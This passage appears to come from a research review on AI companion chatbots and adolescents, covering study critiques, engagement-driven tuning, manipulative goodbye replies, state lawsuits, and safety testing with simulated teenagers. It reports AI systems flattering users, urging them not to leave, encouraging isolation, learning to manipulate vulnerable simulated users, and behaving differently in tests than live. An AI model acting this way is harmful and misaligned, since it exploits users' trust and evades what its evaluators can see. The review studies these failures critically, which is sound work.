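The published ratings don't support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the children found the two chatbots similarly helpful. They drew it because the difference in helpfulness wasn't statistically significant, but that difference is larger than the one in trust, which they count as real. In a simple comparison of each child's two ratings, calculated from the published averages and spreads, the difference in helpfulness would be significant however the ratings were correlated (p of about 0.002 at most).

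The discrepancy may come from the team's adjustments for characteristics such as age. Unless researchers first subtract the average age from each child's age, a model of this kind can end up testing the gap at age zero. The result matters for design because Kim and colleagues suggest that reminders about AI's limits could make chatbots seem less human without making them seem less helpful. Their own figures suggest that the transparent chatbot did seem somewhat less helpful, although the children still rated it as fairly helpful.

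The experiment also can't show that the children disliked the reminders themselves, because the transparent chatbot was cooler and more impersonal, and the student in its transcript sounded more nervous. Kim and colleagues didn't test a chatbot that was warm but still said it had no feelings.

According to their parents, children who preferred the relational style had poorer family relationships than those who preferred the transparent style (46.6 against 51.9, on a scale with a norm of 50 and an SD of 10). They also reported more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9) and stress (55.8 against 51.6). They had worse friendships than children who liked both chatbots, but not significantly worse than children who preferred the transparent one. The groups didn't differ significantly in depression, and no two groups differed significantly in social isolation after correction for multiple comparisons.

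The paper describes the relational style as especially appealing to vulnerable adolescents, which is a little misleading. The style appealed to most children, including many who weren't struggling, and those who preferred it were close to the norm for anxiety. The 35 or so who preferred the transparent chatbot were the unusual group, with anxiety half a standard deviation below the norm.

The study also didn't measure dependence or displacement. The children read someone else's conversation for a few minutes and never used either chatbot, so their ratings are first impressions. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, adults' initial enthusiasm for a warm chatbot faded while their attachment grew. Children's ratings of a transcript can't show whether they would respond the same way.

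Kim and colleagues found no link between children's age and how humanlike they found the chatbots, although younger children trusted the relational chatbot slightly more. The children were aged 11 to 15, which is a narrow range. The parents also rated the same chatbots, but the paper doesn't analyse their ratings. Comparing these with the children's ratings would be an easy way to test whether adolescents see chatbots as more humanlike than adults do.

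### Reasons to expect less harm

Adolescents have to go to school, which limits how much human contact a companion can displace during term. A 14-year-old who uses a companion will usually still sit next to other people, eat lunch with them and work with them on group projects. Many adults lack this protection. For example, a man who works from home can spend a week talking only to a companion.

School does more to keep adolescents in contact with their peers than to ensure they can be open with them. On the same panel as Ha, Alison Lee of the Rhythm Project said that schools no longer really focus on human connection. Lee's team had expected the most isolated young people to report the most problematic AI use. Instead, the strongest predictor was feeling unable to be open with others, regardless of how many connections they had. A boy can spend all day with classmates and still feel that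 he can only talk to the chatbot.

The Nuffield Foundation's *Social thinning in a digital age* (2025) raises the question of whether the focus on digital technology overlooks a decline in the relationships and places that once supported adolescents. If a town has closed its youth club, an adolescent there may be using an AI companion during evenings they would otherwise spend alone, not with friends.

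Some teenagers also use chatbots to practise interacting with people. In the census, 40% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had practised conversations or social skills with AI. The share was 46% among those who felt lonely at least sometimes and 36% among the rest. BusinessGhana reports that 39% in Robb and Mann's survey had applied such practice in real life. Far fewer had named conversation practice as a use of companions, so some probably interpreted the question about applying it broadly. Neither survey measured whether the practice helped.

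Ha and colleagues acknowledge that AI may offer guidance to adolescents who struggle to find it elsewhere, including those who are rural, disabled or LGBTQ+ or have little access to counselling. Neugnot-Cerioli makes the more general point that adolescents may also benefit more than adults from well-structured support because they are so responsive to feedback. Their sensitivity suggests that the effects could be larger than in adults, but it doesn't determine whether those effects are good or bad.

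The novelty may also fade for teenagers, as it did for most adults in the three-week Replika trial, but nobody has run an equivalent trial with them.

Earlier alarm about social media is another reason for caution. Nick Allen, a clinical psychologist on the panel, said that after 15 or 20 years researchers still lack good answers about its effects on young people's mental health, even though many people consider the harm settled. This shows how easily people can accept a plausible story about adolescent vulnerability before the data support it, though it isn't evidence that social media is safe and doesn't apply directly to companions. Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) says that minors may be more susceptible to emotional and relational harm, but that such harm has occurred among adults too and the evidence on minors is limited.

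### When an adult result carries over

To find out whether age changes the effect of a companion, researchers need adolescents and adults in the same study. They can then fit a model such as

loneliness = a + b × use + c × teen + d × (use × teen),

where "teen" is 1 for adolescents and 0 for adults. The effect of use is b for adults and b + d for adolescents, so d measures how much age matters. In statistical terms, age is a moderator if d is not zero. If d is close to zero, with a narrow margin of error, the adult result carries over.

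Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, show how easily such a test can mislead. In their survey of 20,847 adults, people who used AI daily were slightly more depressed, and the link differed significantly between age groups. It was significant at ages 25 to 44 and 45 to 64, but not at 18 to 24. Yet the abstract describes the link as strongest "among younger users", which could lead readers to expect an even stronger one at 15.

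The survey doesn't show that young people are safe, either. Only 214 respondents aged 18 to 24 used AI daily, compared with 1,159 aged 25 to 44. By a rough calculation, the survey could easily have missed a link between AI use and depression in the youngest group as strong as the one among 25- to 44-year-olds. It also can't show whether AI use caused any of the depression.

A simple trial would need about 12,560 participants, half of them adolescents, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 SD between the effects on adults and adolescents. That is four times as many as it would need to detect a single effect of the same size.

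The questionnaires also have to work alike at different ages, a property called measurement invariance. Suppose a person's score depends on her true loneliness as follows:

score = k + m × true loneliness.

If m is 1 for adults but 0.5 for adolescents, perhaps because teenagers find some of the questions irrelevant, a companion that makes both groups 0.4 points lonelier will raise adults' scores by 0.4 and adolescents' by only 0.2. The companion will therefore seem half as harmful to adolescents. Comparing effects requires the same m in both groups, and comparing how lonely the groups are requires the same k too. Kim and colleagues measured social isolation with a scale designed for adults, so a 12-year-old and a 40-year-old with the same score may not be equally isolated.

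If no study has covered both adults and adolescents, researchers can adjust an adult result for known differences between the groups. Suppose using a companion reduces the time lonely adults spend with friends by 30 minutes a week, and the time other adults do by 10 minutes. If half of the adult users are lonely, the average reduction is 20 minutes. If only a fifth of adolescent users are lonely, the predicted reduction for adolescents is 14 minutes. This prediction is reliable only if lonely adolescents respond like lonely adults, and the developmental argument is that they don't. Neugnot-Cerioli likewise warns that findings on dependence in young adults "do not automatically generalize to adolescents".

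### Consent and the limits of research with minors

Adults can decide for themselves to accept the risks of a trial, but for a minor, researchers normally need a parent's consent and the child's own agreement, known as assent. Kim and colleagues obtained a parent's consent online and then had the parent pass a separate survey link to the child. SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) also reached children through parents who belonged to its survey panel.

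Requiring parental consent protects children, but it also affects who takes part. Adolescents who hide a companion from their parents, or whose parents barely speak to them, are unlikely to join a study that their parents have to approve. Kim's results suggest that children with poorer family relationships are more drawn to a relational chatbot, so the consent process may exclude some of the adolescents most relevant to the research. Ethics boards can sometimes waive parental consent, but a waiver is harder to justify when the study itself might cause distress.

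Researchers can't promise a teenager full confidentiality, because they may find evidence of abuse or suicidal thoughts in her chats and have to act on it. They need to tell her so beforehand, and she may then keep those subjects out of the chats they can see.

Ethics boards usually accept more than a slight risk to a child only if the child might benefit. That makes it difficult to give companions to adolescents who don't have them, but smaller experiments are still possible. *An Experimental and Qualitative Comparison of the Quality of Dating Advice* reports a randomised experiment with 404 adolescents that compared advice from parents and AI. Researchers could also randomly give half of a group of teenagers who already use a chatbot for company a less relational version for a few weeks. This would test the effect of a relational style in real use, which Kim's transcripts could not, without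 introducing anyone to a companion.

Observational studies can follow minors for longer. ASU News reports that Ha is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study that will use their phone data to examine how digital interactions affect their relationships and mental health. Including both partners could help show whether one partner's technology use affects the other.

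Allen estimates that a traditional research project takes six or seven years from first idea to outcome, long enough for a 12-year-old who might have taken part to become an adult.

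## How the pursuit of engagement could produce dependence

Academic studies of adolescents take years, but a chatbot company can finish an experiment on its users in a day. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company behind the companion app Chai gave different groups of users different versions of its chatbot and tracked them for about twelve hours to see which version kept people talking longest.

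Critics fear that experiments like this push chatbots towards making their users dependent. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies earn more when users stay longer and come back more often.
2. They therefore tune their chatbots on engagement, such as messages sent and return visits, or on users' approval.
3. This tuning favours flattery, constant availability, memory, notifications and appeals not to leave.
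4. These features make users more dependent or displace their human relationships.

If the argument is right, a company could end up with dependent users without anyone there wanting them.

### What companies earn from engagement

Companion apps make money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) argues that all three reward longer use. The case is clearest for advertising, which PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried at the time of the study. With a flat subscription, a girl who chats for three hours a day pays no more than one who chats for ten minutes, and she costs more to serve because every reply uses computing power. The company gains from her extra hours only if they make her more likely to renew or to buy something else.

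Return visits therefore matter in almost every business model, while time spent matters mainly in some. Irvine and colleagues describe retention, the share of users who come back, as the overall measure that companies often aim to improve. Retention is a particular concern for companion apps because many have sessions as long as those of gaming platforms but lose many users in the long run.

Satisfied users also come back. No published figures show how much more a company earns from a dependent user than from a satisfied one.

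### How ratings can select for flattery

Suppose a girl tells a chatbot that her best friend didn't invite her to a party. The chatbot could reply that she deserves better friends and that it will always be there for her. Or it could say that being left out hurts, but that her friend may have left her out by mistake and she could ask her about it tomorrow. The table gives invented results for many girls in her position.

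| Reply | Gave a thumbs-up | Had made up with the friend a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 80% | 20% |
| Balanced | 60% | 50% |

A company can use the ratings without retraining the chatbot. In Chai's system, the chatbot wrote several candidate replies, and a second model, called a reward model, picked the one with the highest predicted score. Suppose there are four candidates, each equally likely to be flattering or balanced, and the reward model predicts the thumbs-up rates correctly. At least one candidate will be flattering 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), so girls will see a flattering reply that often instead of half the time.

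Retraining the chatbot on the ratings has a similar effect. A common method rewards highly rated replies and penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case,

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(rating / β),

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. If β is 0.1, the 20-point gap in approval multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by e², or about 7.4, and its share rises from 50% to 88%. If β is 0.05, it rises to 98%. A modest preference among users can thus become near-uniform behaviour in the chatbot.

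The company could add the later outcome to the score, for example as approval + w × reconciliation. The balanced reply would then score highest if w were greater than two-thirds. But the company receives the thumbs-up within seconds and will probably never learn whether the two girls made up.

### What happened when companies tuned their chatbots

Something like this happened in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this included validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like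 it. OpenAI released the update and began to withdraw it within days.

This is good evidence that training on approval can make a widely used product more sycophantic, although OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The quick withdrawal also shows that companies have reasons to avoid flattery when it becomes obvious.

Chai tuned its chatbot for engagement more directly. Irvine and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether a user would keep talking, and conversations became up to 70% longer while retention rose by more than 30%. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent any message after it. Suppose a boy writes that he has to go to dinner. "Enjoy your meal" will usually end the conversation and count as a failure, while "Wait, there's something I need to tell you" will count as a success if he asks what it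 is. A reward model trained this way could learn to give higher scores to replies that urge users not to leave, even if nobody at the company had thought of such replies.

But training on approval can also make a chatbot do less to prolong conversations. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot partly on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can add to its messages. In a live test, the version tuned most strongly for these reactions received 28% more of them, though they were still rare, rising from about 10 to 13 per 10,000 messages. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. The chatbot became more cheerful, as the argument predicts. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions and used "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, because people often leave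 a heart at the end of a conversation.

The behaviour that tuning favours depends on what the company measures. A companion's friendly goodbye can score well if the company counts the hearts users give to messages, but it scores badly if the company counts how many messages follow.

Flattery may nevertheless be an easy way to bring users back. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the team works. They used simulated users to compare rewards. Choosing replies for their predicted effect on return visits raised a separate estimate of retention by 0.78 percentage points. Choosing replies only for how likely users were to agree with them raised it by 1.47 points, almost as much as the 1.54 points from a combination of 26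 signals that the team had designed.

Return visits are a weak guide for choosing a reply because they depend on many other things, while agreement shows up in the user's next message. The simulated users of the agreement-seeking chatbot also wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as people confiding less, not feeling better. They warn that their simulation can rank rewards but can't measure how large the rewards' effects are, so the effects behind 1.47 and 1.54 may be less similar than those figures suggest.

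The team judged the narrower rewards too risky to try on real users and released a version trained on the combination. In a three-week trial with about 6,700 people in each group, the share who returned after a week rose by 2.6 percentage points. Users agreed with the chatbot more, but they also voiced more insights. A company can therefore raise retention while encouraging things that a therapist would welcome, although the trial didn't measure whether users became dependent. Slingshot AI defends the use of retention by arguing that people have to come back to benefit from treatment. That argument is reasonable for a course of treatment but less suited to a companion app with no point at which treatment is complete.

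Average ratings can also hide harm to a few users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. If a real chatbot did this to a small group of isolated teenagers, the company's average ratings would barely show it.

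### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

Researchers have studied companions' appeals not to leave more directly than any other feature. De Freitas and colleagues tested six companion apps by having GPT-4o play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two people read each reply to the goodbye and judged whether it was emotionally manipulative, for instance by making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or acting as if they needed permission to leave.

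| App | Manipulative responses to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. With Flourish included, the average is 31%. The abstract also refers to "real farewells", but the study tested real apps without real users. PolyBuzz has the highest rate, which matters for adolescents because it had more users than any other companion app in the device logs that Maheux and colleagues studied.

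These rates don't show that tuning on engagement produced the appeals. Chai, whose developers had published a method for maximising engagement, had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose from popular characters, and the creator of a jealous vampire, for example, may have wanted him to object when people leave. De Freitas and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the behaviour comes from training, developers' instructions or something else, and whether designers know how common it is.

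To test whether the appeals work, the team had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave a randomly chosen response, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Response to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
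|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something left to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The paper describes the largest effect as up to 14 times more engagement. This is correct for messages, but it sounds more dramatic than it is because people who received a neutral goodbye sent hardly any further messages. The most effective appeal kept people for only about 80 seconds longer. About three-quarters of the people who replied to an appeal repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely, as they would with a person.

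In De Freitas's experiment, curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed, but enjoyment didn't. Some of the extra messages came from people telling the companion it was being creepy. This undermines Irvine and colleagues' assumption that longer conversations are a sign that users find the chatbot captivating.

The last column suggests that companies' own interests protect users only from the crudest appeals. Grabbing the user's arm or pleading made people much keener to quit, which gives companies a reason to avoid both. Hinting at something left to say kept people longest and didn't significantly increase their intention to quit, so a company that tracked both results would have good reason to use it.

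The appeals can only affect people who say goodbye. Users did so in about 12% of conversations in two datasets of recent chatbots, and in 23% of those with Cleverbot, an older one. The share was sometimes above half in the longest conversations, so the heaviest users are probably the most exposed. The experiments didn't test whether repeated appeals make anyone more dependent. Dependence in a teenager means trouble controlling her use over weeks or months, which is much more than the small loss of control when an adult stays in one conversation for another minute.

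### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

The best evidence on flattery and human relationships comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which reports five studies with 3,075 American adults. The researchers instructed one chatbot to agree with and support the user's views, and another to stay neutral and offer several perspectives.

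In the first study, 228 people said what kind of support they would want with a personal problem. They wanted understanding and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI (by 0.77 and 0.64 SD). In the second, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the chatbots, and those who used the sycophantic one felt they had received more understanding and validation. Its practical advice seemed no better. Flattery therefore gives people something they normally want from friends and family.

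In the third study, 592 people discussed a problem with a chatbot and then imagined talking about it with a friend, partner or relative. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, they expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD). That feeling could lead to displacement, because a boy who feels he has finished discussing a quarrel has less reason to raise it with his father. But participants reported these reactions after only one conversation, and nobody checked whether they later spoke to the person they had imagined.

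A three-week trial randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. Compared with the neutral group, people in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD). They were also nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. They didn't spend less time with other people.

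Unchanged time and lower satisfaction could mean that the chatbot replaced some of what people get from human contact without reducing the time they spend on it. But the study compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, so it measured the effect of flattery, not of using a chatbot. The researchers also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because flattery would make the most difference there. The difference in satisfaction was small, and the researchers had planned to treat it as exploratory.

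In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three chatbot styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice. A company that let users pick a style would therefore still have many users with a flattering chatbot, even if it never trained on ratings.

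### Which parts of the argument have evidence

The other features in the argument have received less attention. Constant availability needs no tuning, because software runs at all hours unless someone limits it. Memory might matter, since OpenAI has seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases. But people in Ibrahim's trial felt increasingly understood even though their chatbot retained nothing from earlier conversations. None of the company experiments above tested notifications.

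*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) suggests two more features to examine. Conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and for over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These are correlations, and a long role-play that someone enjoys will contain many romantic messages if its theme is romance.

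| Claim | Direct evidence | Still inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Companies earn more when users stay and return | Apps sell advertising, subscriptions and extras | How much dependent users add to revenue |
| They tune chatbots on engagement or approval | Companies' own accounts of Chai, Meta's chatbot, Ash and ChatGPT | Whether PolyBuzz, Talkie and others do the same |
| Tuning favours flattery and appeals to stay | ChatGPT's 2025 update; simulations; Meta's chatbot became more cheerful but ended conversations sooner | Whether tuning caused the appeals found in companion apps |
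| These features increase dependence or displacement | In adults, lower satisfaction with social interactions, and more attachment to warmer chatbots | Lasting loss of control; less time with other people |

The last step of the argument, that flattery and warmth create dependence, is the weakest. Researchers have shown that both change how adults feel about a chatbot and, to a small extent, about other people, but not that either makes people unable to stop using it. Nagata and colleagues report that people who see chatbots as more humanlike and empathetic consistently have stronger attachment and more problematic use, but becoming attached may also lead users to see a chatbot as more humanlike.

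None of these experiments was designed to study minors, and De Freitas and colleagues list adolescents as a subject for future research. The closest evidence comes from Kim's study, in which most of the 11- to 15-year-olds preferred a chatbot with a relational style. If adolescents rate real conversations the way they rated the transcripts in that study, training on their approval would favour that style, but this would not establish whether the style makes them dependent.

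### What the companies say

OpenAI denies that it tries to maximise the time people spend on ChatGPT. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well," and that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and, after the sycophantic update, changed how it uses feedback. In a joint post, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab said that ChatGPT "isn't designed to replace or mimic human relationships", but acknowledged that some people use it that way.

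In the same statement, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits measure usefulness better than minutes spent, since a good tool can be quick. But they can't distinguish a boy who checks his chemistry every evening from one who can't sleep until he has spoken to the chatbot. Both return every day, and both may subscribe. OpenAI's denial is therefore compatible with the argument, which depends only on companies rewarding return visits or approval.

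Chai's developers, by contrast, wrote openly that a social chatbot should above all be engaging and entertaining (Irvine et al., 2023). Meta's researchers trained on users' heart reactions alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and reported that helpfulness fell as they gave the hearts more weight.

### Laws, inquiries and lawsuits

Regulators and courts can make engagement less profitable by penalizing companies for the harm it causes. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement with their companion chatbots and how they test the chatbots for harm to children. The orders are part of a study and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. *Top 4 Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Davidson,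 2026) described the inquiry as still active in April 2026.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, also enacted in 2025, requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours of continuous use, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Few adolescents would ever see the reminder, because even the heaviest user in the logs from Maheux and colleagues averaged just under three hours of typing a day. Legislators had dropped an earlier provision against features that encourage excessive engagement, such as unpredictable rewards, so the law doesn't stop companies from tuning chatbots for engagement.

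New York enacted a law on companion chatbots in 2025, and Davidson reports that several other states have followed. She also describes proposals from researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and elsewhere for deeper changes to the product. They suggest that companions should encourage outside relationships and could even be designed to mature and depart, since the relationship otherwise has no natural end. A company that charges a monthly subscription has little reason to voluntarily design companions that leave.

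State attorneys general have moved from inquiries to lawsuits. Kentucky's case against the developer of Character.AI was the first by a state over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). By then, the company had announced that it was withdrawing open-ended chat from minors. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT causes behavioural addiction, according to PBS.

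On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abusing that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that policies should apply to the whole industry. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August.

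These are allegations, and the courts could decide most of them without ruling on dependence or displacement. A state can win a consumer protection case by showing that a company misled people about safety, whether or not its users had trouble stopping. The cases are also against OpenAI and Character.AI, not PolyBuzz or Talkie, which had the highest rates of manipulative replies when users said goodbye.

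In a separate investigation, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June on behalf of 42 states, according to Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The subpoena demands records on sycophancy, how the company keeps users engaged, and how ChatGPT treats minors. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating. If the records include experiments on return visits, they could show whether versions of ChatGPT that brought more users back also kept more of them awake at night.

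## What developers should measure before release to adolescents

Before releasing a chatbot to teenagers, a company can measure how the chatbot behaves, how teenagers use it, and how their lives change, including whether it keeps them awake. Most published testing covers only the chatbot's behaviour.

### Behaviour, use and outcomes

Behaviour is what the chatbot writes, for example that it missed a user. Use is what teenagers do with the chatbot, such as chatting after midnight. Outcomes are changes in the rest of their lives, including their sleep, friendships and loneliness.

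A chatbot's good behaviour doesn't guarantee good outcomes for its users. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot every evening that her friends are ignoring her, and it always replies with sympathy and suggests that she talk to her sister. Each reply would pass a behaviour test, but the girl may keep coming back for the sympathy and never speak to her sister.

Patterns of use can mislead too. A boy who chats for only ten minutes a day, always before supper, might use that time to get over quarrels he would otherwise have settled with his friends. A teenager who chats past midnight for two weeks after a funeral might have lain awake anyway.

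A model can behave differently in tests than with real users. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on an update to ChatGPT, reports that the share of acceptable replies in simulated conversations about self-harm fell to 90.1%, from 96.7% with the previous model. But when OpenAI tried the new model on real users, it saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It released the model and said it would investigate the disparity. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, so they may have exposed a weakness that few real users encounter. The live experiment may also have missed rare failures.

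### Tests with simulated users

It would be wrong to try an untested chatbot on a distressed 14-year-old, so researchers have a second language model play the user. Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested Replika this way in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*. They created nine characters with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or the misogynistic beliefs of the "incel" community, and a clinical psychologist picked the most suitable description of each.

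Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the characters. Each character first exchanged about 40 messages with Replika to get acquainted, because companion apps may treat new accounts differently. It then brought up risky situations, such as withdrawing from friends. Another program scored how well each of Gemini's messages fitted the character and the conversation so far, and had Gemini rewrite low-scoring messages up to twice. GPT-5 then labelled each of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful or harmless.

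GPT-5 labelled 15.2% of the replies as harmful. In the scenario most relevant to displacement, a depressed character withdraws from other people, and 46.9% of replies were harmful, including "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." The published percentages imply that this was 15 of 32 replies in two conversations, so the result shows that Replika could encourage isolation but is a poor estimate of how often it does. When Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI, 35.7% of all replies were harmful.

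Neither overall figure is a rate for ordinary use, because the researchers chose risky scenarios. The characters also weren't specifically teenagers, and the Replika accounts were paid ones with the companion set to act as a boyfriend or girlfriend.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test built around users aged 13 to 17. Twelve clinicians helped design it and wrote 106 scenarios, many of which branch. When a chatbot suggests telling a parent, for example, the researchers copy the conversation, and the simulated teenager agrees in one copy and declines in the other. Any systematic difference between the copies must then come from the teenager's answer. The team ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade them against 22 criteria.

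They ran every scenario with and without a "teen-aware" prompt, a hidden instruction that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to encourage support from trusted people and avoid fostering emotional dependence. They based the prompt on the principles for under-18s that OpenAI announced in *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*.

| Criterion | Failure rate without the prompt | With the prompt |
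|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Response to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

A short instruction therefore made a large difference to emotional dependence, which is encouraging because any developer could add one today. However, even with the instruction, 67% of results only partly met the criterion and only about 18% fully met it, up from about 4%. The instruction also did not help teenagers who hinted at suicide without mentioning it.

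A chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario, and scenarios had about nine versions on average, so these rates can be much higher than the share of conversations that go wrong. For example, a chatbot that failed one version in ten at random would fail at least once in 61% of scenarios with nine versions (1 − 0.9⁹).

The branches show what happens when a teenager turns down other people's help. Without the prompt, declining help raised the failure rate on emotional dependence by 17.6 percentage points, and the rate rose for 17 of the 18 chatbots. With the prompt, it rose by only 1.6 points. Developers should pay particular attention to this result because isolated teenagers may be the most likely to refuse help. In the reasoning that some chatbots record before replying, the usual reason for skipping a recommended step was that the teenager had already refused it.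 A tactful friend might also hold back, but would probably suggest it again the following week.

The test can't show whether a chatbot would do so, because Mock and colleagues stopped after 20 exchanges. No adolescents checked whether the simulated teenagers sounded like them. Developers could extend the method by having a simulated teenager return every evening for a month, with the chatbot's memory switched on.

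Developers should also test every personality that a teenager can choose. Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that teenagers can make ChatGPT friendlier, warmer and more enthusiastic, which may conflict with OpenAI's rule against encouraging emotional dependence. A score from the default setting is weak evidence about a girl who has turned the warmth up to its maximum.

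### How far to trust automated graders

These tests depend on a language model to grade the conversations, because 32,555 are too many to read by hand. Juneja and Lomidze checked 250 of GPT-5's harm labels against human ones and found that it was 86.8% accurate. But if 15% of those replies were harmful, a grader that labelled every reply harmless would have been 85% accurate.

A grader can estimate the overall rate of harmful replies fairly well while misclassifying many individual replies. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and that a grader flags 90 of them, along with 72 of the 850 harmless ones. Its accuracy is 86.8%, and its estimate of the harm rate is 16.2%, close to the true 15%. But it has missed 40% of the harmful replies, and 44% of the replies it flagged are harmless. Such a grader might be adequate for comparing two versions of a chatbot, provided it makes the same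 mistakes with both, but not for finding the replies that need fixing.

Graders are also weakest at recognising some of the behaviour most relevant to dependence. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) had 20 language models classify 2,123 Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 86%. Even the stronger models struggled to recognise manipulation, and they often flagged harmless conversations. The best scores may be too high, because the one person who labelled the conversations revised the labels after seeing the models' answers.

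In the SAFE-Teen test, Claude's grades matched the clinicians' majority judgment in 91% of cases, but most of those cases concerned only whether a criterion was relevant to the conversation. Agreement on the quality of the reply was more modest (0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and was based on only 58 cases. Developers who publish scores should therefore report the grader's misses and false alarms separately for each criterion, including emotional dependence.

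### What the companies publish

Of the five companies in the table, only OpenAI appears to regularly publish a score for emotional reliance among under-18s. The best available figures for the other four come from outside tests, including *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), which simulated users in crisis. Roth reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic will start predicting when users are underage* that Anthropic has been working on a way to identify and remove users under 18.

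| Company | Own published measure or policy | Outside results |
|---|---|---|
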